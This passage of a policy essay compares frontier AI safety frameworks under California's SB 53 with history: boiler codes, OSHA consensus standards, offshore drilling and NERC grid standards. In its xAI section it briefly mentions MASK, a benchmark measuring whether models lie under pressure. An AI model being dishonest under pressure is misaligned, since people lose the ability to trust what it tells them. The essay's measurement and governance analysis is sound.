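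xAI published two versions six months apart, which makes for a better test. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from December, the company "references" NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the Forum's best practices, with red-teaming protocols as its example of the last. It writes that it integrates them into benchmarks and safeguards. The document also contains two numerical conditions for release. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark, and had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure. xAI does not attribute either number to a standard.

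By June, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) still had the sentence on NIST and ISO, but the sentence no longer mentioned the Forum. In its account of how it accepts risk, xAI had replaced the two numerical limits with a general promise to keep risks acceptable with a margin of safety. Since xAI cited the same NIST and ISO documents before and after, these documents seem neither to have required the limits nor to have prevented xAI from dropping them.

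Outside material did change other parts of xAI's framework. The December version covered malicious use and loss of control. The June version has four risk domains, including harmful manipulation, which xAI credits to the EU code. Its information security is now based on NIST 800-171, a federal standard for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' systems. In December, xAI also reported that specialists from SecureBio, NIST, RAND and EBRC had helped it identify the steps in making a biological or chemical weapon that its filters should block. That is a real safeguard with outside content, but the content came from consulting experts, not from a published standard.

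Google has one framework, while OpenAI and Anthropic each have two. The overview in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) credits the wider discussion of such frameworks, and a footnote cites British government guidance, METR, the Forum's technical reports and documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Anthropic's SB 53 framework. The footnote is an example of the fourth step of the circle, but it doesn't establish that Google copied a threshold from any of these sources.

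The best example of outside influence is Google's use of a RAND report on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. RAND defines a series of security levels by the attackers each should withstand. Google uses this scale but chooses which level to recommend. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a GovAI researcher, explains that the April 2026 version of Google's framework raised the recommended level for dangerous misuse capabilities from RAND's level 2 to Google's own "2+". The additions cover insider threats and well-resourced attackers outside government. Google adopts RAND's goals but not its concrete measures, and cites RAND's caution that those measures are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

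Across the three companies, outside documents shaped security and the list of risks, but none visibly set the point at which a dangerous capability stops a release.

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it reviewed and protection for model weights in eleven, but quantitative benchmarks were rare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every provider below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most near zero on looking for unknown risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that frontier frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative limits on risk, unlike risk management in aviation and nuclear power.

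That report found that frontier frameworks do not yet fully align with international risk management standards. The standards are therefore not empty, since they include requirements that companies aren't meeting. A law that required compliance with them would change company practice even if it let companies set every limit themselves.

### Three firms and one limit

Suppose Larkfield and two fictional competitors, Tarn and Oxbow, test their models with the same 1,000 requests for help with biological weapons. Larkfield releases a model only if it answers at most 1 request. Tarn allows up to 10, and Oxbow up to 50. Their association wants to publish a consensus limit, and a new law will require auditors to use it.

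If every member has to agree and none will accept a limit stricter than its own, the consensus is 50. Larkfield and Tarn already meet that limit, and Oxbow would veto anything lower. The association might also avoid the argument by recommending a limit "appropriate to the risk", which would be weaker still because a fourth firm could then choose 200. The standard does no harm on the day it comes out, but problems start when Larkfield is losing customers to Oxbow and notices that it could relax its limit from 1 to 50 and still pass.

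If the firms vote by majority and each prefers the option closest to its own limit, they choose 10. Larkfield and Tarn prefer 10 to 50, and Tarn and Oxbow prefer 10 to 1. The result depends on Tarn, the firm in the middle. If Tarn also allowed 50, the majority would choose 50. If two voters from outside the industry joined the vote and wanted a limit of 1, as Larkfield does, that limit would have three of the five votes, whatever Tarn preferred.

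The audit rule matters as much as the vote. The table shows the loosest limit, in answers per 1,000 requests, that each firm could adopt and still pass.

| What the auditor checks | Larkfield | Tarn | Oxbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The association's limit, adopted unanimously | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| The association's limit, adopted by majority | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The firm's own framework, which it may rewrite | any | any | any |
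| The firm's own framework, with no loosening allowed | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| The same, plus a regulator's maximum of 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

California's rule is closest to the third row, but it has no auditor and requires firms to publish and justify each change. A ban on loosening would protect Larkfield's strict limit without improving Oxbow's. Firms that experimented with a strict limit would also be stuck with it, so they might start with loose ones. Only the approach in the last row both keeps the best practice and raises the worst, and it needs a public official who can defend the number 5.

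Firms can drift toward the weakest limit without any vote. Google judges whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable partly by looking at what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If a similar model is already available with few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release. But if Oxbow releases a weakly protected model first, Larkfield can use it to justify weaker safeguards, and Tarn can then point to both. Google also writes that some safeguards have much less value to society unless the whole industry adopts them, which is an argument for a legal minimum.

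### What a circular reference can still do

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains that SB 53 lets a company say, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law "merely provides disclosure of intent". That conclusion goes too far, because the law also requires large developers to comply with what they disclose.

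That duty is the best reply to the charge of circularity. While xAI's December framework was in force, releasing a model that answered 1 in 10 of the restricted questions would have given California's Attorney General a case for a penalty. Before SB 53, breaking the same promise would mainly have brought xAI some bad press. When Anthropic published its own SB 53 framework, it made the related argument that by formalizing what responsible developers already do, the law keeps them from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition grows. A developer can still abandon a commitment if it does so publicly.

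Making promises enforceable also gives a company's lawyers a reason to make fewer of them. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a voluntary safety policy alongside the document they wrote for regulators, and both say the voluntary policy covers practices that go beyond the law. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy is harder for California to enforce. xAI may have removed its numbers for this reason, but it may have had other reasons, such as a better test.

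A circular reference can also bind companies that lag behind common practice, though it requires nothing new of the leaders. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claim to do, which levels the playing field. By METR's counts, a law requiring every element that most of the twelve policies share would make three companies add capability thresholds and one add protection for its model weights. None would have to add quantitative benchmarks, because too few companies use them for the practice to count as common.

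The remaining defense is that disclosure now produces evidence for better rules later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments may entrench bad policies if they act early on AI and may leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by letting companies design their own practices, making them disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies ways to check their claims. So far the checking is the weaker half. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that without audits, enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, and *Trust but Verify* agrees that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

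Some of the evidence is already public, though. A comparison of xAI's two frameworks shows that the company once thought it could state a numerical limit for dangerous biology and chemistry questions. If a regulator wanted to set a minimum and the industry said no such number was possible, the regulator could start by asking about xAI's limit.

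## Case histories of laws that adopted engineering standards

Lawmakers have given industry-written standards far more force in other fields than in frontier AI. American states began making a boiler code compulsory in the 1910s. The federal government adopted many workplace standards in 1971, and its offshore drilling rules relied heavily on the oil industry's own standards when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010. Boiler regulation is usually considered a success and drilling regulation a failure, but it is hard to tell how much the standards contributed to either result.

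### Steam boilers

In 1880, 170 steam boilers exploded in the United States and killed 259 people, according to insurance records that Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported the next year. *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, by Cook, a California state safety engineer, reports 300 to 400 violent explosions and 400 to 500 deaths a year by the early 1900s. Factories were also installing more boilers, so the risk from any one boiler may not have grown.

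The boiler makers' association campaigned for inspection laws in several states between 1890 and 1896 and failed every time. Meier (1903), in *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service*, blamed legislators' sympathy for the buyers of portable boilers, which powered farm machinery and oil wells. These owners had the worst safety record. Meier had found reports of 1,985 explosions in country districts between 1886 and 1896 and only 157 in cities and towns, although the towns used far more steam power.

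On March 20, 1905, a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. An inspector had passed it the previous December, according to *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), published in The Locomotive, the magazine of the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Massachusetts responded by setting up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908, according to *140 Years and Counting* by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Ohio and Michigan then wrote their own codes, and manufacturers had to satisfy each state separately. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* quotes a campaigner for uniform laws who had seen a boiler with twenty-two stamps on it.

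ASME set up a committee in 1911 to write one code for the whole country. ASME notes that Meier, who proposed it, was then president of both ASME and a boiler company. The chairman was a consulting engineer who had served on the Massachusetts board. The other members included professors, boiler manufacturers, a steel producer and an insurance engineer. A larger advisory committee added railroads and boiler users. Neither membership list includes a representative of the people who worked near the boilers.

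The Industrial Accident Commission of the State of California's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916) reprints a covering letter in which the committee said the rules would not cause undue hardship by "departing too widely from present practice". That sounds much like the circularity of frontier AI frameworks, but the code set numerical requirements. New boilers needed a factor of safety of five, meaning that their bursting pressure had to be at least five times their working pressure. A boiler that would burst at 600 pounds per square inch could therefore run at no more than 120. A manufacturer that had been using a factor of four had to change its designs or pressure ratings, even if that factor was normal practice.

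Some manufacturers opposed the pressure limits, and one accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. Such sabotage was possible in principle, since an antitrust case decades later arose from committee members' use of the code against a competitor.

California adopted the code starting in 1917. The state's draft order made the 1914 edition "a part of these Orders", which is incorporation by reference in the strict sense and a static reference. The Industrial Accident Commission asked two committees to draft the boiler orders, with members from manufacturers, boiler users, insurers, city governments and unions, and then held public hearings. It changed the code's paragraphs on existing boilers. It also printed the whole code with the orders, so nobody had to buy part of the law separately. By 1925, Cook notes, a reader had to pay $1.30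 plus postage for the main pamphlet.

The draft also let a manufacturer install a boiler without ASME's stamp after the Commission and another certified inspector jointly inspected it, but the boiler then needed a factor of safety of six. At that factor, the boiler in the example above could run at only 100 pounds instead of 120. An inventor could therefore depart from the standard without first persuading the committee, by accepting a lower pressure limit known in advance.

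Other states chose different forms of reference. A bill in the Maine Legislature directed a state board to write rules that followed the code and ASME's later amendments "as nearly as practicable", after a public hearing. This was close to a dynamic reference, except that ASME's amendments would take effect only through the board's rules. Alabama combines fixed and dynamic references, citing the 2017 edition of the ASME code but the "current edition" of a companion inspection code, according to the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors' *NB-370, National Board Synopsis*. ASME recounts that by the early 2000s, 49 states had adopted parts of its code, which had grown from 114 small pages to more than 16,000.

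### What reduced the explosions

It is hard to say how much the code reduced accidents. ASME says equipment built to the code has an outstanding safety record but gives no figures, and no known national series counts explosions on the same basis before and after 1915. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors counted 2,087 boiler and pressure vessel incidents in North America in 1996, but that count can include minor mechanical failures, so it is not comparable with the 170 explosions of 1880.

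Besides the ASME code, improvements in materials and inspection that began long before it were also making boilers safer. Hartford had insured and inspected boilers since 1866, and it had a direct financial reason to find defects before they caused a claim. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (c. 1916) puts the cost of inspection at about half of premium income. The company's inspectors found nearly 1.7 million defects between 1906 and 1915, more than a tenth of them dangerous. Hartford had also written its own boiler standards in 1888, which the manufacturers' association adopted a year later. Steel had replaced wrought iron in boiler drums before 1900.

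The history of steamboat boilers is a reason to be careful about crediting laws for safety gains. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* found that an 1852 federal law dramatically reduced explosions at first. But boilers had been getting safer per person-mile from the beginning, and federal research on boilers may have helped more than explicit regulation.

The best accident figures come from railroad locomotives, which were regulated separately. In 1911 Congress created binding rules for locomotive boilers and sent federal inspectors to enforce them. Deaths from locomotive boiler failures fell from 91 in the year ending June 1912 to 10 in the year ending June 1936, according to the chief inspector's report in Boiler Maker and Plate Fabricator's *Outlook Bright for Boiler and Plate Fabricating Industries* (1937).

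A few years later, Congress extended the law to the other parts of the locomotive, a case even more relevant to frontier AI. The new rules almost exactly copied rules that more than 170 railroads had certified as already in force on their own lines. The chief inspector considered the railroads' rules adequate, but the railroads kept running defective engines whenever repairs were inconvenient. Much like SB 53, the law made companies do what they already claimed to be doing, but it also gave inspectors the power to take a locomotive out of service.

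The results took years to appear. Failures of steam locomotive parts killed 62 people in 1917, the first full year of the wider law, and 72 in 1923, so writing the rules into law was clearly not enough by itself. By 1936 deaths had fallen to 16, and the share of inspected steam locomotives with defects had fallen from 65 percent in 1923 to 12 percent. Railroads were also retiring locomotives in the 1930s, which would have improved the figures even without inspections if they scrapped the worst ones first. Still, this is fairly good evidence that a copied industry rule can become useful when somebody outside the company enforces it.

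### Workplace safety

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 created a federal agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), with authority over millions of workplaces, but the agency would start without any rules. Section 6(a) therefore let the Secretary of Labor adopt any "national consensus standard" or existing federal standard without notice and comment. The power lasted two years from April 28, 1971, according to *Kiewit Power Constructors* (2018), a decision by OSHRC, the independent commission that hears employers' challenges to OSHA citations.

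OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970* (1970) required a consensus standard to come from a nationally recognized standards organization whose procedures showed that the people affected had reached "substantial agreement". The resulting regulation, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *1910.1 Purpose and scope*, gives two reasons: industry already knew these standards, and interested people had already had a chance to express their views.

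That reasoning is flawed because a company's engineer may happily agree to a sentence of good advice in a voluntary standard but would object to the same sentence if violating it meant a fine. The committee had agreed on what employers ought to do, and Congress treated that as agreement on what the law should punish.

OSHA adopted thousands of provisions at the end of May 1971, about a month into the two years it had to do so. Some had little to do with serious danger, and critics often mocked the agency for its rules on the shape of toilet seats. In 1978 OSHA revoked more than 900 provisions. Other provisions it had adopted were advisory in the original standards, where "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement, and OSHA had trouble enforcing them as law. In 1984 it revoked more advisory and repetitive provisions.

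OSHA also applied some rules to employers they were not written for. One provision requires facilities for quickly flushing the eyes and body of anyone exposed to corrosive materials. It came from federal rules for companies that manufactured or supplied goods under government contracts, and OSHA at first applied the rules it took from that source only to those kinds of operations. According to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, OSHA removed that limit in September 1971 without notice and comment, extending the rules to other employers, including construction companies. A construction company was still contesting that decision in 2018.

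OSHA found it even harder to update old standards than to remove them. Its 1971 limits on chemicals in workplace air came largely from a 1968 list by a private association of industrial hygienists, which the same federal contracting rules had already adopted. In 1989 OSHA tried to add or tighten limits for 376 substances at once. A federal appeals court threw out the update in 1992 because OSHA had not justified each limit individually. Most of the 1971 limits were still in force more than fifty years after OSHA adopted them.

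The Act made this likely because section 6(a) let OSHA adopt a text within weeks, without hearing from anyone, but any later change required full rulemaking under section 6(b). A legislature that wants a quick start on frontier AI could make the same mistake by adopting today's evaluation methods in one vote and requiring years of procedure to replace them. It could avoid this by giving each adopted text an expiry date, so that an agency would have to reconsider the text to keep it.

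According to OSHA, worker deaths fell from about 38 a day in 1970 to about 15 a day in 2023, while employment grew. We can't tell from these figures how much the consensus standards contributed, because they also reflect every other change in American workplaces, including the move from factories to offices. Adopting the standards quickly did give inspectors rules to enforce from the start, which a case-by-case process could not have done.

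### Offshore drilling

The American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's main trade association, lobbies the government and writes engineering standards through its technical committees. By 2010 the Interior Department had incorporated dozens of those standards into its offshore rules. Oil Change International's *API is compromised says Deepwater report* points out that the Minerals Management Service, the Interior agency that enforced the rules, also had a conflict of interest because it collected the government's revenue from drilling.

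On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 workers. In January 2011, a national commission reported that BP and its contractors had made identifiable, preventable mistakes that put "in doubt the safety culture of the entire industry" (quoted in Rusch, *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*).

One of the mistakes concerned the negative-pressure test, in which a crew lowers the pressure inside the well and checks whether anything flows in, a sign that the cement seal has failed. The Deepwater Horizon's crew got abnormal readings and explained them away. Federal rules did not require the test, and no industry standard covered how to run or interpret it. A company could therefore comply with every incorporated standard while improvising one of its most important safety checks.

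The commission also found, as quoted in ThinkProgress' *Spill Commission*, that API's role as the industry's principal lobbyist undermined its reliability as a standard-setter, and that API regularly resisted rules that regulators believed would make drilling safer. It reported an industry representative's complaint that API's standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could easily meet. The imaginary firms Larkfield, Tarn and Oxbow got the same result when they needed a unanimous vote. Because the Interior Department relied on API's standards, federal law had the same weaknesses.

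API replied that the commission had wronged the industry's workers by judging all of its companies on one accident (Van Ryan, 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*). One blowout is weak evidence about an entire system of standards, but the commission also had data on offshore deaths. Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers died at more than four times the rate per hour worked in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The regulations differed. Britain, for example, had since 1992 required each operator to produce a safety case, a structured argument that its own installation was safe.

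After this, regulators made more of API's standards mandatory. In October 2010 the Interior Department required offshore operators to follow API's Recommended Practice 75, a safety management standard that had been voluntary since the 1990s. It also incorporated an API document on isolating parts of a well that might leak. A 2016 rule incorporated API's standard on blowout preventers, the stacks of valves meant to seal a well in an emergency.

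The government also added its own requirements. Operators had to run negative-pressure tests on wells with subsea blowout preventers. An independent third party had to verify that a preventer's blades could cut the drill pipe, and a professional engineer had to certify the well's casing and cementing design. A 2013 rule required outside audits of operators' safety programs. The Interior Department broke up the old agency so that the people enforcing safety no longer collected revenue.

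The independence of the auditing system is less clear. The commission wanted an industry safety institute separate from API, but API created the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organization in 2011. Oil Change International's *Compromised API set for key safety role* objected to the plan at the time, and the regulator later approved the Center to accredit auditors. It is also too early to tell whether the new rules achieve their main purpose of preventing blowouts on the scale of Macondo, which are so rare that a decade or two without one is weak evidence.

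### Who checked, and what they could measure

Incorporation by reference seems to have worked better where inspectors could act on what they found. Hartford lost money when a boiler it insured exploded, so it had reason to act. The federal locomotive inspectors had no money at stake, but they ordered 3,377 locomotives out of service for repairs in their first year. The Minerals Management Service, by contrast, had some incentive to keep oil production going.

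Even inspectors with a stake in a boiler's safety can miss defects, as the Brockton explosion suggests. Inspectors could not see cracks inside a boiler's lap seams, where two plates overlapped. California's draft orders allowed for this with stricter limits, capping the pressure in lap-seam boilers at 165 pounds and requiring a higher factor of safety if the boiler's age was unknown.

California also supervised the insurers whose inspections it relied on. It exempted insured boilers from its own annual inspections only if the insurer's rules conformed to the state's orders and its inspectors passed a state exam. The insurer had to report each inspection to the state within 21 days. If it refused or canceled coverage, it had to tell the state immediately and give its reasons, which helped state inspectors identify the boilers most likely to explode.

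Measurable requirements helped because two inspectors could check the same boiler and get roughly the same answer. Recommended Practice 75, like other management standards, is much harder to check. But measurable standards can also become badly outdated, as OSHA's chemical limits did, and being easy to enforce is a problem when the number is wrong.

The regulator's ability to judge the text probably mattered most. California assembled people who understood boilers and then changed parts of the code. OSHA adopted far more material than anyone could have examined in a month. Before 2010 the Interior Department often lacked the expertise to challenge API's engineers, and it did not notice, or did not fill, the gap around the negative-pressure test. A frontier AI regulator that lacked such expertise would have trouble telling whether Standard 100 had left out a critical test.

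### How far the comparison goes

These cases can't establish that incorporation by reference works under certain conditions. Because they are famous, they are not a fair sample of the thousands of standards in American law, most of which have probably neither prevented nor caused a disaster. Nobody randomly assigned similar states to adopt the boiler code or go without it. The features that seem to explain success also tend to occur together, because a government that can judge a standard can usually afford inspectors.

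It is harder to tell whether a safety standard works for frontier AI than for boilers, because there are only a handful of developers and no record of catastrophes. Suppose five developers each have a 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and a new standard cuts that to half a percent. The chance of seeing no catastrophe over twenty years would be about 37 percent without the standard and 61 percent with it, so twenty years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the standard worked. With more than 300 boiler explosions a year, anyone keeping a proper count would have noticed a halving almost immediately.

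Regulators could instead count smaller failures, as Hartford's inspectors counted defects, but they would need to agree on what a defect is. Engineers broadly understood why a crack in a boiler plate was dangerous, but AI developers and outside testers still disagree about which test results predict real harm. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that what an AI evaluation should measure is more contested than an airworthiness standard, and that rapid changes in capability keep changing what audits before release must assess. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that carmakers have an established safety standard, ISO 26262, while frontier AI lacks relevant standards.

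Governments may not act until after a disaster. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that many industries got rigorous outside oversight only after serious incidents, and the boiler makers' failed campaigns before Brockton fit that pattern. The paper gives aviation as a partial exception. Aviation leaders supported federal certification in 1926 because they thought airplanes would not reach their commercial potential without it. Leading AI companies might support binding standards for the same reason, though they would then have a strong interest in writing them.

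Insurers are an unlikely substitute for now. They helped create American fire codes, but CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes them as backing away from AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, has published a more hopeful argument that insurers could reduce harm from AI, but only if many conditions are met. Experience is presumably one of them. Hartford had been inspecting boilers for fifty years when California proposed letting certified insurance inspectors do the state's inspections, and the frontier AI industry is much younger than that.

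## Case histories of standards bodies supervised by an agency

Governments regulating boilers, workplaces and offshore drilling mostly took standards that private bodies had written for voluntary use and made them law. The United States has gone further for the power grid and company accounts, where it relies on private bodies to keep writing binding rules under federal agencies that can reject them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's rules under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), and the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes accounting rules under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Industry's fights with both bodies over particular rules are the best evidence of how much control it kept.

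### The grid before 2005

American utilities began writing voluntary operating guides in 1962. After the 1965 Northeast blackout, they formed a national council, NERC's predecessor, which could not fine anyone. First and Faugust (2025), in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*, write that compliance "relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest". Both are FERC lawyers writing in a personal capacity.

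The voluntary system had some logic, because one utility's failure can black out its neighbors, which gives them good reason to press it to follow the rules. But in the late 1990s the council's own panel and a federal task force both concluded that the rules had to become mandatory as the industry grew more competitive. The council helped draft a bill and the main trade associations supported it, but Congress failed to pass it for years.

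In August 2003 a blackout cut off power to more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada and cost about $10 billion. Investigators found that violations of NERC's voluntary standards had contributed directly. Two years later Congress passed a law on how such standards are made. According to First and Faugust, it used the industry's wording almost verbatim, so the companies that would have to follow the standards had helped write the law.

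### How a grid standard becomes binding

Section 215 of the Federal Power Act (section 824o in the U.S. Code) lets FERC certify one organization to write and enforce reliability standards, and FERC chose NERC in 2006. NERC's rules must keep it independent of the companies that use, own and operate the grid, while giving them fair representation in choosing its directors. FERC makes the final decision on every standard, which counters opponents' argument that such arrangements hand public power to private parties.

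A standard normally goes through these steps:

1. Somebody requests a new or revised standard, and a drafting team, made up largely of industry volunteers, writes it.
2. NERC posts the draft for at least 45 days of comment and holds a ballot in the last ten.
3. The draft passes if at least 75 percent of the ballot pool responds and two-thirds of the weighted vote is in favor. If it fails, the team usually revises it and tries again.
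4. NERC's board adopts the standard and files it with FERC.
5. FERC approves the standard, which makes it binding, or sends it back.

The weighting keeps the largest group of voters from outvoting the others. Voters belong to ten segments, such as transmission owners, generators and small electricity users, and every segment with at least ten voters counts equally. A vote in a segment of 100 counts a tenth as much as a vote in a segment of ten. In a segment with fewer than ten voters, each voter gets 10 percent of a full segment's weight, so three voters together get 30 percent.

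In practice this favors big utilities more than the formula suggests. NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), a white paper on reforming the process, reports that the two segments for electricity users are chronically short of members. A company can also vote once in every segment for which it qualifies. Several respondents to NERC's survey complained that this lets large utilities, which may own power lines and plants as well as sell electricity, dominate the ballot.

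FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but it must not defer to NERC on how a standard affects competition. If FERC disapproves of any part of a standard, it has to send the standard back, because it can't change the text itself. It can, however, order NERC to submit a standard on "a specific matter", and FERC's regulations let it set a deadline. NERC must respond to the order, though it may propose a different solution that works equally well.

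In its 2006 rules for the new system, FERC warned NERC against standards that merely reflected the "lowest common denominator" of industry practice. An oil industry representative later used the same phrase about API's drilling standards. Unlike the drilling regulator, FERC expected this problem from the start.

### The first 107 standards

NERC submitted its first 107 standards together. FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007), better known as Order 693, approved 83 and left 24 pending until NERC supplied more information. FERC sent none back, but it ordered NERC to improve 56 of the 83 it had approved, so only 27 of the 107 got through without a delay or an order to change them. First and Faugust count more than 330 separate instructions in the order.

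One commenter objected that the law lets FERC approve or remand a standard but not approve it on conditions. FERC replied that approving the standard, which then took effect, was separate from using its power over specific matters to order a better one. Inspectors could therefore enforce the standard while NERC worked on its defects. OSHA also adopted a large amount of imperfect text at the start, but no one was required to fix it later.

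FERC has kept to this approach ever since. As of May 2025, according to First and Faugust, it had remanded only three standards, three interpretations and one definition. Between January 2007 and March 2016 alone, it issued 819 directives about standards. Most of its influence came from ordering changes to standards it had approved, so a count of rejections would understate its role.

Industry complained that FERC was dictating details and ignoring NERC's expertise, while FERC complained that NERC was slow. NERC had estimated that most standards would take 12 months and complicated ones 15, but the average was close to 22. After three years, NERC had dealt with only about 15 percent of the directives in Order 693.

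In March 2010, FERC found that industry voters could delay an ordered standard indefinitely by voting it down, and it told NERC to change its rules. The resulting rule, section 321, lets NERC's board act when the ballot fails to produce a standard that FERC has ordered. The board can hold a conference and a new vote with a 60 percent threshold, or it can have a compliant standard drafted. The board first used this power in 2024.

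### Fourteen years of cold-weather standards

Power plants can freeze when people most need heat. First and Faugust trace the early efforts to prevent this, and FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025) covers the later ones.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2011 | After a February freeze causes outages in the Southwest, FERC and NERC staff recommend preparing power plants for winter. |
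| July 2013 | A NERC committee ranks extreme weather a "low priority". NERC then ends its work on a cold-weather standard. |
| 2014 | Another freeze strains the grid. NERC relies on guidelines and training. |
| January 2018 | A freeze hits the South Central states. |
| July 2019 | FERC and NERC staff publish their report on the 2018 freeze, which leads to a new standards project. |
| February 2021 | Outages in Texas and nearby states leave over 4.5 million people without power, and at least 210 die. |
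| June 2021 | NERC files its first cold-weather standards, which require plans, inspections and training. |
| August 2021 | FERC approves them without ordering changes. |
| October 2022 | NERC files EOP-012-1, a standard on protecting plants from freezing. |
| February 2023 | FERC approves it and orders changes within a year. |
| February 2024 | NERC files a second version. |
| June 2024 | FERC approves it and orders more changes within nine months. |
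| January 2025 | NERC's board bypasses the industry ballot on a third version. |
| April 2025 | NERC files the third version. |
| September 2025 | FERC approves it, effective October 1. |

The first approved standard came ten years after the recommendations. The worst delay came from the 2013 decision to drop the project, which First and Faugust call one of NERC's "most regrettable missteps". The committee had concluded that the 2011 freeze had only isolated effects and that guidelines were enough. As of 2019, however, a third of the generator owners and operators in one survey still had no provisions for winter.

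FERC shares the blame because it could have ordered a cold-weather standard at any time after 2011, just as it ordered standards on solar storms in 2013 and physical attacks on the grid in 2014. An agency's power to order standards helps only if the agency notices that one is needed.

FERC was much more effective once it had a written standard to respond to. The first version of EOP-012 let a plant's owner declare that technical, commercial or operational constraints excused it from protecting the plant. FERC told NERC to write objective criteria and have someone review the owners' claims. The third version removes references to "unreasonable cost" and "good business practices", and requires an enforcement body to check every claim. NERC had proposed giving owners of existing plants five years to install protection, but they now get four years for new measures and two years for fixing existing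 ones.

Industry voted against the third version of the standard. The last draft that went to a ballot won 44.54 percent of the weighted vote, short of the two-thirds it needed (NERC, 2025). NERC's board then told the standards committee to prepare a version that met FERC's order, and that version became law after a public comment period, without another ballot.

The standard still allows an owner to be excused if protecting a plant would cost so much that the plant would close early. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued that nobody could judge such claims objectively. FERC approved the standard over that objection but ordered NERC to report data every two years.

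It is too early to say whether the standard prevents outages. According to the minutes in NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026), NERC's president congratulated the industry in February 2026 on doing better in a severe freeze, but he is not a neutral judge, and storms differ. There is a longer record for NERC's mandatory standard on trimming trees near power lines. Trees touching lines helped cause the 2003 blackout. First and Faugust report no cascading outage from that cause in the twenty years since Congress passed section 215, though they acknowledge that this could be "sheer luck".

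### Accounting rules and Congress

Congress gave the SEC authority over public companies' accounts in the 1930s, and the SEC has mostly left the details to private bodies. Since 1973 it has recognized the standards of FASB, a board whose members work full time and give up their previous jobs. The SEC presumes that financial statements are misleading if they depart from generally accepted accounting principles, so in practice public companies have to follow FASB's standards.

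The SEC's recognition of FASB standards is a dynamic reference, so when FASB revises a standard, companies' legal duties change without an SEC vote. Each new version of a NERC grid standard, by contrast, needs FERC's approval. But the SEC can overrule FASB and write accounting rules itself, and FERC has no equivalent power over NERC.

The SEC's power to overrule FASB does not always make the rules stricter. In 1977 FASB told oil and gas companies to use a single method of accounting for exploration costs. Smaller producers protested that it would make their profits look worse. In 1978 the SEC concluded that neither existing method was good enough. It let companies keep using either one while it worked on a third, and FASB suspended its requirement.

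The bigger fight began in 1993, when FASB proposed that companies deduct the value of employee stock options from their reported profits. Technology companies opposed it strongly because they paid many of their workers with options and usually recorded no cost. In 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a nonbinding resolution against the proposal, and a bill in Congress would have required the SEC to approve every new FASB standard. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, urged FASB to back down, which he later called his biggest mistake in the job. FASB's final standard in 1995 encouraged companies to deduct the cost but let them disclose it in a footnote instead.

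Before 2002, FASB's parent foundation depended partly on donations from accounting firms and the companies whose accounts FASB's rules governed. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced these donations with a compulsory annual fee on public companies, based mostly on their market value. That year the foundation also made it easier for FASB to pass a standard by lowering the votes required from five of seven to four, which reversed an increase it had made in 1990 after complaints from business.

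FASB made companies deduct the cost of stock options in December 2004, even though the House had voted 312 to 111 that summer for a bill to limit the requirement. The scandals had discredited the requirement's opponents, and many companies had already begun deducting the cost voluntarily, so FASB's new funding may not fully explain why it held firm.

The financial crisis was a harder test of FASB's independence. FASB required banks to record certain assets at fair value, roughly their current sale price, and banks were reporting huge losses on mortgage securities that hardly anyone was buying. At a hearing on March 12, 2009, members of a House subcommittee told FASB's chairman to change the rules quickly or Congress would. FASB adopted changes on April 2, after about two weeks of public comment, with one part passing by a single vote.

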